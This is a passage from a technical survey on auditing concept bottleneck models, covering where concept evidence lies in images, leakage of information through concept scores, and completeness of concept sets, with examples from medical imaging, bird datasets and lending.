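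A concept model trained on these labels learned the same pattern, with an odds ratio of 0.25 for erythema on images it had not seen. Its concept accuracy could therefore look good on dark skin because it repeats the labellers' omissions. Software for finding label errors did not help. Li and colleagues tested three detectors on images that are labelled free of erythema in SkinCon but have captions that mention it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.65, while ranking images by how often their disease comes with erythema scored 0.72. One detector also flagged erythema labels on dark skin as suspect three to four times as often as those on light skin, so a team that removed the labels it flagged could have deleted correct ones.

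### Where in the image the evidence lies

The *energy pointing game* tests whether a concept's score comes from the right part of the image. An attribution method first produces a map of how much each pixel contributed to the concept's score, and a human annotator supplies a mask, which marks the region that shows the concept. Let $R$ be the set of pixels inside the mask and $a_p$ the contribution of pixel $p$, with negative contributions set to zero. The pointing score is the share of the attribution that falls inside the mask:

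$$\text{pointing score} = \frac{\sum_{p \in R} a_p}{\sum_{p} a_p}$$

The broadest comparison so far is *CBM-Bench*, by Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026). They trained six supervised bottleneck models, three times each, on CUB and on a subset of Pascal-Part, which has outlines for 89 parts of animals, people and objects. (Their third dataset, PartImageNet, has too few concepts for its task.) Besides a standard CBM, they tested CEM, which represents each concept by a vector, and MCBM, which adds noise to limit what each concept can carry. The other three models pass on hard (yes-or-no) concepts: AR-CBM, which predicts concepts one after another, and two versions of SCBM, which model the correlations between concepts.

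The table gives the results on birds. The pointing scores use three attribution methods. Grad-CAM produces a coarse map from a late layer of the network, Guided Grad-CAM sharpens that map with pixel-level gradients, and Input×Gradient multiplies each pixel by its gradient. The last two columns come from a test with edited images, described below.

| Model | Concept accuracy | Pointing, Grad-CAM | Pointing, Guided Grad-CAM | Pointing, Input×Gradient | Swapped-in attribute detected | Removed attribute no longer reported |
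|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 95% | 28% | 65% | 22% | 28% | 61% |
| CEM | 96% | 40% | 68% | 29% | 33% | 52% |
| MCBM | 72% | 26% | 53% | 29% | 33% | 59% |
| AR-CBM | 96% | 38% | 65% | 27% | 34% | 50% |
| SCBM, amortised | 96% | 37% | 68% | 29% | 34% | 52% |
| SCBM, global | 96% | 34% | 66% | 26% | 31% | 51% |

Five of the six models have a concept accuracy of 95% or 96%, yet with Grad-CAM at most 40% of the attribution falls in the annotated region. As a baseline, a map spread evenly over the image would score the mask's share of the area. The CUB masks whose sizes Alshami and colleagues list cover the whole bird, mostly 8% to 20% of the image. If the attribution scores use those masks, the models do better than an even spread, but even a score of 40% leaves most of the attribution outside the bird. Scores based on whole-bird masks also couldn't show whether a model predicts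 "yellow crown" from the crown or the tail.

On Pascal-Part, where each mask covers a single part, the Grad-CAM scores are only 6% to 7%. The listed sizes of the 89 parts average about 5% of the image, so the models score barely higher than a heatmap spread evenly over the image would.

The standard CBM scores 22%, 28% or 65% on the same birds depending on the attribution method. The ranking of models also changes with the method. On CUB, the rank correlation between Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM is 0.54, and between either of them and Input×Gradient it is about zero. On Pascal-Part, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM rank the models similarly (0.94), but Input×Gradient tends to reverse the order. A developer could therefore choose the method that gives its model the best score. An auditor should specify at least two methods in advance and not treat a difference of a few points between models as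 meaningful. The finding that part-level grounding is weak holds for all three methods, since no model scores above 10% on Pascal-Part.

Alshami and colleagues also measure *semantic coherence*, which is how similar the evidence behind a concept's score looks from one image to the next. They use a separate vision network, DINOv2, to summarise the highlighted region of each image that shows the concept, then average the cosine similarity of these summaries over all pairs of images. The six models score 46% to 52% on birds and 34% to 40% on Pascal-Part. This test needs no region masks, but a concept can score well while relying on the wrong evidence. For example, a "crown colour" score that always rests on the whole bird would highlight very similar regions in every image.

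### Altering the image

A low pointing score could come from an error in the attribution map rather than in the model. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by changing the image and checking whether the concept score changes as it should.

Raman and colleagues define the *local region* $L_j(x)$ of concept $j$ as the smallest set of pixels that fully determines it. Changes outside that region should not affect the concept's score $g_j$. Their most severe test searches for the altered image $x'$ that moves the score furthest while leaving the local region intact:

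$$\max_{x'} \big|g_j(x') - g_j(x)\big| \quad \text{subject to } x'_a = x_a \text{ for all } a \in L_j(x)$$

They ran this search on artificial images in which each position holds either a triangle or a square, chosen independently, so one shape gives no clue about another. Networks of three to seven layers all learned the concepts perfectly. Even so, the search moved the scores, which range from 0 to 1, by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in the seven-layer networks. Stopping the training early, penalising large weights and training on adversarial examples did not solve the problem without reducing accuracy.

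This is a worst case, because no camera or X-ray machine would produce most of the images that such a search finds. A milder test blacks out one region at a time and compares how much a concept's score changes when its own region is hidden with how much it changes when an unrelated concept's region is hidden. In the triangle-and-square images, a seven-layer network passes easily, with average changes of 0.50 for the concept's own region and 0.05 for the unrelated one, although the adversarial search could move its scores by the full range. The masking result is probably more relevant to a hospital.

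The same kind of model does badly on birds. Masking the right part changed the score by 0.113 on average, and masking an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one photograph, the model still predicted the tail colour after the researchers blacked out the tail. The gap was wider (0.144 against 0.095) on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes where the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons. Raman and colleagues suggest using models with richer concept representations, such as CEM, which were harder to disturb. But on birds, masking the right part changed CEM's scores by only 0.035, and masking an unrelated part changed them by 0.034, so the scores are stable but not grounded in the parts they describe.

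Their advice about training data has better support. They varied how many of the available combinations of concepts the model saw in training. In a further test, they compared real images that shared the same value for a concept and recorded the largest difference in that concept's score. The difference fell as the number of combinations rose. This fits the theorem, because a concept is harder to guess from other concepts when it often appears without them.

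Alshami and colleagues avoid masking because a black patch can disturb a network. Yan and colleagues control for this by also removing a control region of similar size from the same image. When they trained their model to depend on the right region, removing that region lowered the concept's score by 0.2 to 3.3 standard deviations, depending on the dataset. Removing control regions lowered it by at most 0.21. This is better evidence of grounding than the model's high hit rates, because training directly rewarded the model for placing evidence inside the outlines, while the test removed regions in a different way than training did.

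Swapping one attribute for another avoids leaving holes in the image. Bader and colleagues generated photorealistic birds with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Image generators usually draw an ordinary blue jay when given such a prompt, so the researchers also generated a second bird that naturally has the attribute, and linked the early stages of the two generation processes. A vision-language model checked the results and kept the best 50 of 500 images for each combination of bird and attribute. Human annotators then checked a sample for every attribute, and the researchers discarded attributes that failed. The final set, called SUB, has 38,400 images.

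Each image $x$ in the set $\mathcal{D}$ has an inserted attribute $k^+$ and a removed attribute $k^-$. With $\hat{c}_k(x)$ for the model's yes-or-no prediction, the two scores are

$$S^{+} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{c}_{k^+}(x)=1\big], \qquad S^{-} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{c}_{k^-}(x)=0\big]$$

An auditor needs both $S^-$ and $S^+$. In Bader and colleagues' experiments, a model with a separate network for each concept scored 100% on $S^-$ but only 0.4% on $S^+$, because it almost never reported an attribute. People scored 94% and 97%. The best bottleneck model detected 46% of the inserted attributes, below the 50% expected from a coin toss. In later tests by Alshami and colleagues, the models detected 28% to 34% of inserted attributes and still reported the removed attribute in 39% to 50% of images.

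The models may have failed because the pictures are artificial, but Bader and colleagues made this less likely by using only species for which a standard classifier had recognised all 20 generated images. Generated birds with no swapped attribute would be a more direct control. The errors also fit a model that recalls the species' list. In one example, the model gave the altered blue jay exactly the concept values of an ordinary blue jay. Training on labels for individual photographs did not fix this, so the species-wide labels cannot be the only cause.

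### One predictor for each concept

If "bone spur" and "narrow joint space" usually occur together, a model may learn two predictors that respond to the same mixture of both. *Purity* tests for this. Alshami and colleagues compare each true concept $C^*_i$ with each predicted concept $\tilde{C}_j$ through the variation of information, which is the uncertainty that remains about each when one knows the other. They turn it into an agreement score between 0 and 1:

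$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + H(C^*_i \mid \tilde{C}_j) + H(\tilde{C}_j \mid C^*_i)}$$

Purity is the gap between the best and the second-best agreement for each true concept, averaged over all $K$ concepts:

$$P = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(A_i^{(1)} - A_i^{(2)}\big)$$

Models with hard concepts scored higher than those with soft ones on all three datasets, and every model scored lower on the datasets of parts than on the bird dataset.

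The formula has two limits. It uses the best-matching predictor regardless of its name, so swapping the labels "spur" and "narrowing" would leave the purity unchanged. It also gives rare concepts low scores. Suppose a finding appears in 1% of images and has a perfect predictor, and the next-best predictor is unrelated and also fires on 1%. Measured in bits, the gap is only 0.14. For two unrelated concepts that each appear in half the images, it would be 0.67. Purity is therefore more useful for comparing models on the same data than for comparing datasets.

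### Labels from vision-language models

Labels that a vision-language model supplies in place of experts need the same scrutiny. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares such labels with human ones on images of birds, celebrity faces and computer-drawn scenes with simple objects (Shapes3d). All the models used the same concept list, so any differences came from the labels and training methods rather than the vocabulary.

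Label quality varied widely. Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a text description, reached 97% precision and 90% recall on birds, while CLIP reached 53% and 58%. The best labeller on faces, LLaVA, reached 69% and 67%. No labeller was reliable on Shapes3d, where CLIP's precision and recall were about 30%. The researchers suspect that the drawn scenes in Shapes3d were too unlike the models' training data, since the concepts themselves are just colours and shapes. Medical images could pose a similar problem for a general-purpose model.

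Bottleneck models trained on poor labels often still predicted the outcome well. On Shapes3d, a "label-free" model built on CLIP scored 0.96 at the final task (F1, where 1 is perfect), close to the 0.99 of a model trained on the correct labels. But Debole and colleagues found that its concepts were much worse on *disentanglement*, where it scored 0.28 and the model with correct labels scored 0.99. Disentanglement is 1 if each learned concept is informative about only one true concept and 0 if each is equally informative about all of them. On faces, every model scored at least 0.95 at the task, but none trained on machine labels came close to the expert-labelled model in concept quality.

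Their concept scores call for some caution. They report an area under the ROC curve of 0.31 for the label-free model on Shapes3d, although guessing should give about 0.5. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) reports 0.72 for the same method and dataset. Both studies report 0.99 for the model with full human labels, so they agree that this model scores higher but not by how much. *Concepts Worth Having* also found that a conventional bottleneck trained on only 0.71% of the human labels scored 0.92, so at least on these simple images, a few good labels gave better results than a full set of poor ones.

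The vision-language models in Debole and colleagues' study were small even by 2025 standards, and current ones may label much better. To check a newer model, a developer only needs experts to label a random sample. But agreement on ordinary images would not prove that the model uses the right evidence. Bader and colleagues also tested CLIP and similar models on their edited birds, this time having them choose among all the options for an attribute. The best model chose the inserted attribute 47% of the time, compared with 92% for people, and the models picked the removed attribute two to three times as often as expected by chance.

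### Checking a medical image model

An auditor of the knee model would need radiologists to outline each finding on a sample of images. The work required is modest. Yan and colleagues gave their model outlines for only 5% of the training images, and its hit rate rose by 29 to 65 points. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) likewise found that sparse location labels closed most of the gap to full annotation. For an audit, the outlines should come from images that the developer did not use in training. The auditor can then erase the spur and, separately, a similar-sized patch of bone elsewhere in the same X-ray, and compare how each change affects the "spur" score. This does not work for a finding that affects the whole image, such as generally low bone density, because no unrelated region is left to alter.

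At least two radiologists should label the sample independently, without seeing the grade or the model's output, and the developer should keep each radiologist's labels, not just the merged ones. Their agreement shows how much accuracy anyone could expect from a model. If their kappa for sclerosis is only 0.4, a model that matches the official labels almost perfectly may have learned one person's labeling habits, or may be inferring sclerosis from the grade. Written definitions with example images would help to show whether the radiologists disagree about the patient's condition or about what the term means.

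The auditor also needs results for each group of patients in which a finding may look different, and for each hospital and type of machine. Li and colleagues recommend publishing odds ratios by skin tone for every concept, adjusted for disease. The same calculation works for sex, age or scanner if the groups are large enough. Their deduplicated data had 242 images of dark skin. If a concept appears in a tenth of them, the auditor has about 24 positive cases, and a measured detection rate of 80% has a margin of error of roughly 16 points. The auditor may therefore have to collect extra images from smaller groups. Where a finding doesn't show in photographs, as may happen with redness on dark skin, the reference labels should come from an examination of the patient.

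Lenders can run similar tests without any outlines, because a bank record already separates the relevant fields from the irrelevant ones. To test "irregular income", an auditor could change the name of the nurse's payer while keeping the dates and amounts, then change the dates and amounts while keeping the name. If the score changes only when the name does, the concept has the wrong name.

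## Does the decision pass through the concepts, or around them?

A concept score can be based on the right part of an X-ray and still contain information beyond the concept it is named after. Suppose the knee model gives two patients spur scores of 0.62 and 0.71, and a radiologist confirms that both have a spur. Both scores are above 0.5, so concept accuracy counts both as correct. But the label predictor $f$ receives the scores themselves. If the encoder tends to output about 0.71 for knees with a spur and a very narrow joint space, and about 0.62 for knees with a spur and a normal joint space, $f$ can learn to give the first group a higher grade. The explanation would then attribute the effect of the narrowing to the spur.

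### How the extra information gets in

Joint training encourages such differences. The concept loss is lowest when every knee with a spur scores close to 1, but the grade loss falls whenever the scores differ in a way that helps $f$. With the usual loss for yes-or-no concepts, scoring such a knee 0.62 instead of 0.71 adds 0.14 to the concept loss. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, this raises the total by 0.0014, which any larger drop in the grade loss outweighs.

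Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested how far this can go on the knee X-rays. They trained models with only one concept each and compared them with a predictor that received the radiologists' value for the same concept. Depending on the concept, the predictor had a root mean square error of 0.59 to 0.80, while the jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. Any one of the ten scores could therefore pass on nearly as much about the grade as all ten together. These models used $\lambda = 1$, so giving the concept labels equal weight did not prevent the problem.

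Models that learned the concept first, without seeing the grade, had errors of 0.56 to 0.76, much closer to those from the radiologists' values. But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that training the two parts separately does not solve the problem. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the encoder's soft scores for those concepts. Neither concept was ever true of the remaining digits, so a predictor given only the true concept values could do no better than guess. The second network was right 69% of the time.

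The extra information arises because a classifier's score depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", which also indicates something about where the input lies among all the others. For instance, a classifier for the digit 4 might score a 9 slightly higher than a 3, because a 9 looks more like a 4. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even scores for randomly drawn, meaningless concepts leak information, and that the leakage grows with the number of concepts. If the developer trained the encoder first, training did not reward leakage, but an auditor still has to check the scores.

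### An objective without a bottleneck

Koh and colleagues wrote that a bottleneck model's prediction relies on the input "entirely through the bottleneck". This is literally true, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) objects that the usual training objective does not limit what the concept scores contain.

Their argument uses *mutual information*, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Let $z_j$ be whatever $f$ receives for concept $j$, whether a single number or a vector. Ordinary training increases $I(z_j; c_j)$, so that the true concept $c_j$ can be read from $z_j$. A real bottleneck would also require

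$$I(z_j; x \mid c_j) = 0$$

Given the concept, $z_j$ should contain no further information about the image $x$. The usual objective has no term that enforces this, so $z_j$ could encode the entire image and still meet the objective perfectly.

To see how much this matters, Almudévar and colleagues set up tasks whose outcome depended partly on factors missing from the concept set. In two collections of images of simple objects, MPI3D and Shapes3D, every model predicted every concept perfectly. A standard CBM also identified the object's shape 99.9% and 100% of the time. Models that pass on only yes-or-no concepts scored about 24% and 30%, and guessing among the four shapes in Shapes3D would give 25%. Nearly all of the standard model's success therefore came from information outside the concepts, even though its concept and task accuracy both looked excellent. The gap was much smaller where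 the concepts described the outcome well. On birds, the standard model scored 78% and the others 74% to 76%, and on photographs of animals there was hardly any difference.

Almudévar and colleagues then added a penalty on $I(z_j; x \mid c_j)$ to the training objective. With the strongest penalty, accuracy on MPI3D fell to 25%, about what the yes-or-no concepts can support.

### Measuring leakage in bits

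Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose two scores that an auditor can compute. *Concept-task leakage* (CTL) compares how much the model's score $\hat{c}_i$ reveals about the outcome $y$ with how much the true concept $c_i$ reveals:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_i)}{H(y)}, \qquad \Delta_i = I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)$$

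$H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the outcome, so CTL is the share of that uncertainty that the score removes beyond what the true concept would remove. If the difference is negative, CTL is zero, because a score that predicts the outcome worse than the true concept does suggests poor detection, not leakage.

Suppose half the knees in a test set have severe arthritis, so $H(y)$ is 1 bit. If a yes-or-no signal matches the outcome for a share $p$ of the knees in each group, it removes $1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits of uncertainty. The true label for "bone spur" matches the outcome 80% of the time, so it removes 0.278 bits. The model's spur score identifies the outcome 95% of the time, so it removes 0.714 bits. The CTL is the difference, about 0.44 bits. This means that more than two-fifths of the uncertainty about the outcome is removed by information in the spur score beyond whether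 the knee has a spur.

*Inter-concept leakage* (ICL) measures whether two scores reveal more about each other than the true concepts do:

$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\ r(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - r(c_i, c_j)\big), \qquad r(a,b) = \frac{I(a;b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}$$

Here $r$ is the information that two quantities share, relative to the uncertainty in each. Spurs and narrowing often occur together in real knees, so their scores should share some information. ICL measures only what the scores share beyond that. A spur score that rises with narrowing, as in the opening example, would increase both ICL and CTL.

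Parisini and colleagues average each measure over all concepts, which can hide a serious problem. If one of ten concepts has a CTL of 0.44 and the other nine have a CTL of zero, the average is only 0.044. An auditor should therefore ask for each concept's score.

### Do leakage scores predict failures?

If $f$ relies on leaked information, it should do worse when given the true concept values instead of the model's scores, because the true values lack that information. Parisini and colleagues used this to check their measures. For each model, they subtracted the accuracy of $f$ on the true concepts from the accuracy of a new predictor trained on them.

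In one comparison on artificial shapes, two models predicted both the concepts and the outcome with 100% accuracy. When given the true concepts, one was as accurate as the fresh predictor, while the other was 67 percentage points less accurate. CTL and ICL distinguished these two models, as well as similar pairs on two other datasets. Both measures were also close to zero, as expected, for models with hard concepts and independent training.

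Over many models on eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and the loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. ICL usually had a weaker correlation. The lowest correlation for CTL came from images of skin lesions, the only medical dataset, where CTL accounts for about a quarter of the variation in accuracy loss between models. A reviewer could therefore use CTL to decide which models need a closer look, but not to predict how badly a diagnostic model will fail. The correlation may be imperfect partly because of the comparison itself, since Parisini and colleagues point out that a model can respond well to true concepts and still leak.

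They also found that increasing $\lambda$ reduced leakage, but in models with soft concepts leakage levelled off above zero. Logits leaked more than probabilities. A final layer that was too simple for the task also increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons. If $f$ is a weighted sum but the outcome depends on combinations of concepts, joint training can move those combinations into the scores, where nobody can see them.

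Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) studied how leakage relates to the quality of concept detection in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their models sort news articles with pictures into four topics, using 195 concepts. In a jointly trained model, the concepts with the largest detection errors leaked more about the topic than the others, and concepts with high CTL also tended to have high ICL. Early in the training of another model, the score for "athletic performance" differed between articles on food, music and technology, although these topics have little to do with sport. The difference nearly vanished later, as detection improved and a penalty on leakage took effect.

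An auditor short of time could therefore start with the concepts the model detects worst. But good detection does not prove that a score is free of leakage. On another news dataset, an independently trained model had the lowest concept error of the four methods but a CTL of 0.92, the highest in the study. A smaller version of the same model had a CTL of 0.03, so the 0.92 could be an estimation error.

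Moreau and colleagues also added a version of CTL to the training loss, which cut task leakage by 73% and lowered accuracy by about 0.2 points. A model trained on a measure will do well on it, so their intervention test is better evidence. Their full model was the only one of four whose accuracy kept rising as they replaced more of its scores with the reference values.

### What a leakage score depends on

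Researchers cannot observe mutual information directly, so they estimate it from a sample of cases. Parisini and colleagues use distances between neighbouring cases, Moreau and colleagues fit smooth curves to the distribution of scores, and Almudévar and colleagues train small classifiers. These methods can give different values for the same model, so a developer should state which one it used. It should also state how many cases it had, since samples can be small. Parisini and colleagues' test set of skin lesions contained only about 650 images.

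Vectors cause a further problem because the bias of an estimate depends on how many numbers it involves. The experiments with CEM used a vector of 16 numbers for each concept. If we subtracted an estimate for a yes-or-no label from an estimate for 16 numbers, the difference would reflect bias as well as leakage. Computing CTL from the probability that CEM displays avoids this bias, but it would miss leakage through the vector, which is what $f$ uses. As Parisini and colleagues strengthened the concept training, leakage disappeared from the displayed probabilities, but the vectors contained more and more information about other concepts.

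Errors in the concept labels can also make a good model look leaky. Suppose the presence of a spur agrees with the outcome 90% of the time, but the radiologists mislabel one knee in ten at random. Their labels then agree with the outcome only 82% of the time. A model that detected every spur perfectly would have a CTL of about 0.21 even though it had no leakage.

CTL can also make the opposite error, because it compares only amounts of information, not what the information is about. In the earlier example, the nurse's "irregular income" score rose because her payer's name contained the word "agency". If that word predicts default exactly as well as real irregularity does, the CTL is zero, even though the score has nothing to do with her income.

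A simple permutation test would catch this case. An auditor can shuffle the scores among applicants who have the same true label for the concept. This preserves the scores' relationship to the label but removes any other connection with the outcome. If the original scores predict default clearly better than hundreds of shuffled versions, they contain information beyond the label. The test also shows how large an effect can appear by chance in a sample of that size. It does not correct for wrong labels, so it works best on cases that several experts have labelled. A positive result also does not settle whether the extra information is harmful, since some researchers defend certain kinds of leakage.

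### A model that bypasses its concepts

All these calculations start from the concept scores, so they cannot detect a model that makes its decision without using those scores. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, found such a case with images of cartoon robots. A known rule assigns each robot to one of two types based on features such as the shape of its head and feet, so the researchers could compare models under identical conditions and trace the cause of each failure.

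They tested a standard CBM, CEM, ProbCBM (which represents each concept by a probability distribution) and ECBM (an energy-based model, which scores how well an image, a set of concepts and a label fit together). ECBM had a CTL of 0.002, far below the other three, and an ICL of zero, so an auditor who ranked the models by leakage would have chosen it. But until someone intervenes on a concept, this version of ECBM predicts the label from its encoding of the image. The decision does not depend on the concept scores, so extra information in them would be of little use.

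When Skirzyński and colleagues retrained ECBM without the parts of the loss that teach it concepts, its accuracy rose by about 8 points, so the model could classify robots without learning any concepts. The leakage scores come from one training run and the retraining result from four, but the low CTL follows from the design and is unlikely to be a fluke. Almudévar and colleagues also tested ECBM, but they measured its internal representation instead of its concept scores. On Shapes3D, that representation removed 47% of the uncertainty about relevant factors that were missing from the concept set, compared with 18% for a standard CBM.

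A different test by Skirzyński and colleagues did expose a problem in ECBM. They intervened on each model by replacing its concept scores with the same scores rounded to yes or no, so a spur score of 0.71 would become the "yes" that the model had already reported. A decision that depends only on which concepts are present should not change. The table shows the effect on accuracy for the robots selected for intervention.

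| Model | CTL | Change in accuracy, correctly labelled concepts | Change in accuracy, concepts labelled by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.052 | 0 points | −11 points |
| CEM | 0.098 | −18 points | −4 points |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | −18 points | −14 points |
| ECBM | 0.002 | −6 points | −45 points |

The CTL values are for the correctly labelled concepts. With CLIP's labels, the researchers used a "label-free" design in place of the standard CBM.

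ECBM lost accuracy because any intervention makes it switch from the image to the concepts. Leakage in a score affects the decision only if $f$ uses it. The standard CBM with correct labels lost no accuracy, although its CTL was above zero, because its label predictor had learned from the true concept values and so could not learn to use the extra information.

Rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty, so a drop in accuracy is not always a sign of leakage. A spur score of 0.55 may reflect a blurred image, and turning it into a definite "yes" could make the grade worse. This effect is likely to be largest in cases like those Skirzyński and colleagues intervened on, which were robots whose uncertain concepts could easily change the prediction. An auditor could repeat the test on cases with scores near 0 or 1. If rounding 0.97 to 1 changes the decision, legitimate uncertainty is unlikely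 to be the reason. Counting changed decisions is also better than measuring only accuracy, because new errors and new correct answers can cancel out.

### Covering both routes

Supplying the model's own answers exposed the problem in ECBM only because ECBM computes its prediction differently after an intervention. The same test can miss a residual, because a residual stays active after the intervention. For example, the knee system described by Irfan and colleagues combines 50 named measurements with 768 unnamed numbers from the image, and rounding the measurements would leave the unnamed numbers unchanged. If the system relied mostly on the unnamed numbers, its grade would hardly change, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that it follows the measurements.

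The auditor therefore needs to inspect the architecture before running any test, to list every input to the final prediction when nobody intervenes. A diagram may not be enough, because ECBM has a path from concepts to label, and only the code for ordinary predictions shows that the model does not use it by default. The auditor can then run the model on rounded concept values while blocking every other input to the decision, for instance by substituting values from randomly chosen patients. If many decisions change, information is reaching them through the soft scores or around the concepts. Restoring the soft scores and the other inputs one at a time shows which of them affects the decisions. CTL and the permutation test can then identify the concepts that leak.

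| Test | Detects leakage through scores | Detects a path around the concepts | Data needed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTL, ICL and permutation test | Yes, one or two concepts at a time | No | Concept labels for test cases, and outcomes for CTL and the permutation test | The values that $f$ receives |
| Inspecting the architecture | Only whether the scores are soft | Yes, but not how much it matters | None | Code of the deployed model |
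| Rounded concepts with other inputs blocked | Yes | Yes | Test cases, without labels | Ability to replace internal values and rerun |
| Comparison with a predictor trained on true concepts | Only if the concepts are insufficient for the task | Only if the concepts are insufficient for the task | Concept labels and outcomes for training and test cases | The model's final predictions |

Hard concepts are a useful comparison, but they don't guarantee that the decision passes through the concepts. Ten yes-or-no answers can form 1,024 patterns, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts captured more about the data than expected. A model could also make systematic errors, such as reporting a spur in knees that have none but are severely arthritic for another reason. An auditor with concept labels can check whether false reports of spurs are more common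 at higher grades.

A hospital or lender that buys a model may not be able to see or replace its internal values, but it can still use the comparison in the last row if it has concept labels for its own cases. If the purchased model predicts outcomes much better than any predictor built on the true concepts, the extra accuracy must come from something other than those labels. Similar accuracy, however, does not show that the model uses the concepts. When the concepts are sufficient for the task, a model that ignores them can be as accurate as one that uses them, and only someone with access to the models' internal values could tell the two apart.

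## How can one tell that the concept set is incomplete?

A model with an incomplete concept set can predict as well as one with a complete set if it gets the missing information through leakage or a residual, so an auditor has to assess the concept set separately from the model that uses it.

### Measuring what the concepts leave out

The condition that Espinosa Zarlenga sets for a complete list, $I(Y;X \mid C) \approx 0$, compares two amounts of uncertainty about the outcome:

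$$I(Y; X \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid X, C)$$

The first term is the uncertainty that remains once someone knows the concepts, and the second is what remains if they also have the full input. Suppose the radiologists' ten labels leave 0.9 bits of uncertainty about a knee's grade, and adding the X-ray reduces this to 0.6. The X-ray then contains 0.3 bits of information about the grade that the labels lack. If both figures were 0.6, the concept set would be complete, even though nobody could predict the grade perfectly.

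Nobody can calculate the second term exactly for real images, so researchers compare accuracies instead. The *completeness score* of Yeh and colleagues does this for a trained network. The analyst splits the network into an early part, which turns the input into activations, and a late part, which turns the activations into a prediction. Each concept gets a score for how closely the activations match its direction, and scores below a threshold become zero. The analyst then trains a small network to rebuild the activations from the concept scores alone, feeds the result into the unchanged late part, and records the accuracy $A_C$. If the full model's accuracy is $A_M$ and the accuracy of guessing is $A_0$, the score is

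$$\eta = \frac{A_C - A_0}{A_M - A_0}$$

If a model is right 90% of the time on a task where guessing is right 50% of the time, and the concepts alone support an accuracy of 80%, the score is 0.75. Keeping the late part of the model unchanged ties the score to that model, since a new network might use the concept scores differently. In *CEBaB* (2022), a study of restaurant reviews, four concepts (food, service, ambiance and noise) scored above 0.9 for every model. But omitting a single concept can lower the score from 1 to 0, as in Yeh and colleagues' odd-or-even example.

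The same calculation works for the real-world outcome if the analyst trains a predictor directly from the concepts to the recorded outcomes. An auditor of adverse action notices mainly needs completeness for the model's output, because a lender must report what its model scored. For this purpose, it is better to count how often the rebuilt predictions match the model's own than to compare accuracies. Two predictors that are each right about 80% of applicants could disagree about as many as 40% of them, yet a completeness score based on accuracy would still be 1.

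In a strict bottleneck with hard concepts, the concept set is always complete for the model's output, because the label predictor has no other input. Completeness for the outcome shows whether the set suits the task. An auditor should test this first, using human concept labels, because a poor result means the model could become more accurate by using information that the labels don't contain.

The completeness score is only as reliable as the model whose accuracy is in its denominator. In *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) trained models to distinguish bird species within the same family, with few photographs for each task. Their concept model was right 68% of the time and a conventional network 66%, so the completeness score would be above 1. We can learn little about the concepts from this score, because the conventional network had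 overfitted the small datasets.

A score above 1 can also mean that the concept labels contain the answer. In the CUB bird dataset, the labels for the 112 concepts are the same for every photograph of a species, so they identify the species whatever a photograph shows. Yet *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) treats these concepts as complete because they predict the species perfectly. The auditor should ask whether anyone derived the concept labels from the outcome, or knew the outcome when assigning them.

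### Forty concepts for 158 classes

PartImageNet is a dataset of animals and objects with labels for 40 parts and 158 classes. Many classes share the same parts. Photographs of a fox and a leopard could both show a head, a body, feet and a tail, and no predictor could then tell them apart from the part labels. Alshami and colleagues measured the accuracies in the table on this dataset and two others, except for the 100% for birds, which comes from the perfect prediction just mentioned.

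| Dataset | Concepts | Predictor given the true concepts | Models with hard concepts | Standard CBM with soft concepts | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 112 | 100% | 72–73% | 70% | 73% |
| PartImageNet | 40 | about 12% | 9–10% | 71% | 77% |
| Pascal-Part | about 4 per class | not reported | 52–70% | 80% | 89% |

Alshami and colleagues do not report the completeness score, but their figures are enough to calculate it. Guessing among 158 equally common classes is right 0.6% of the time. For the true concepts on PartImageNet, the score is

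$$\frac{12 - 0.6}{77 - 0.6} \approx 0.15$$

For the soft model's own concept scores, it is

$$\frac{71 - 0.6}{77 - 0.6} \approx 0.92$$

An auditor who calculated only the 71% figure would conclude that 40 coarse parts are nearly enough to tell 158 classes apart. The 59-point gap between that figure and 12% must come from information that the soft scores carry beyond the concepts. The models' concept accuracy of 98% to 99% does not reveal the problem, because a model can detect every listed part correctly even when the list lacks what distinguishes one class from another.

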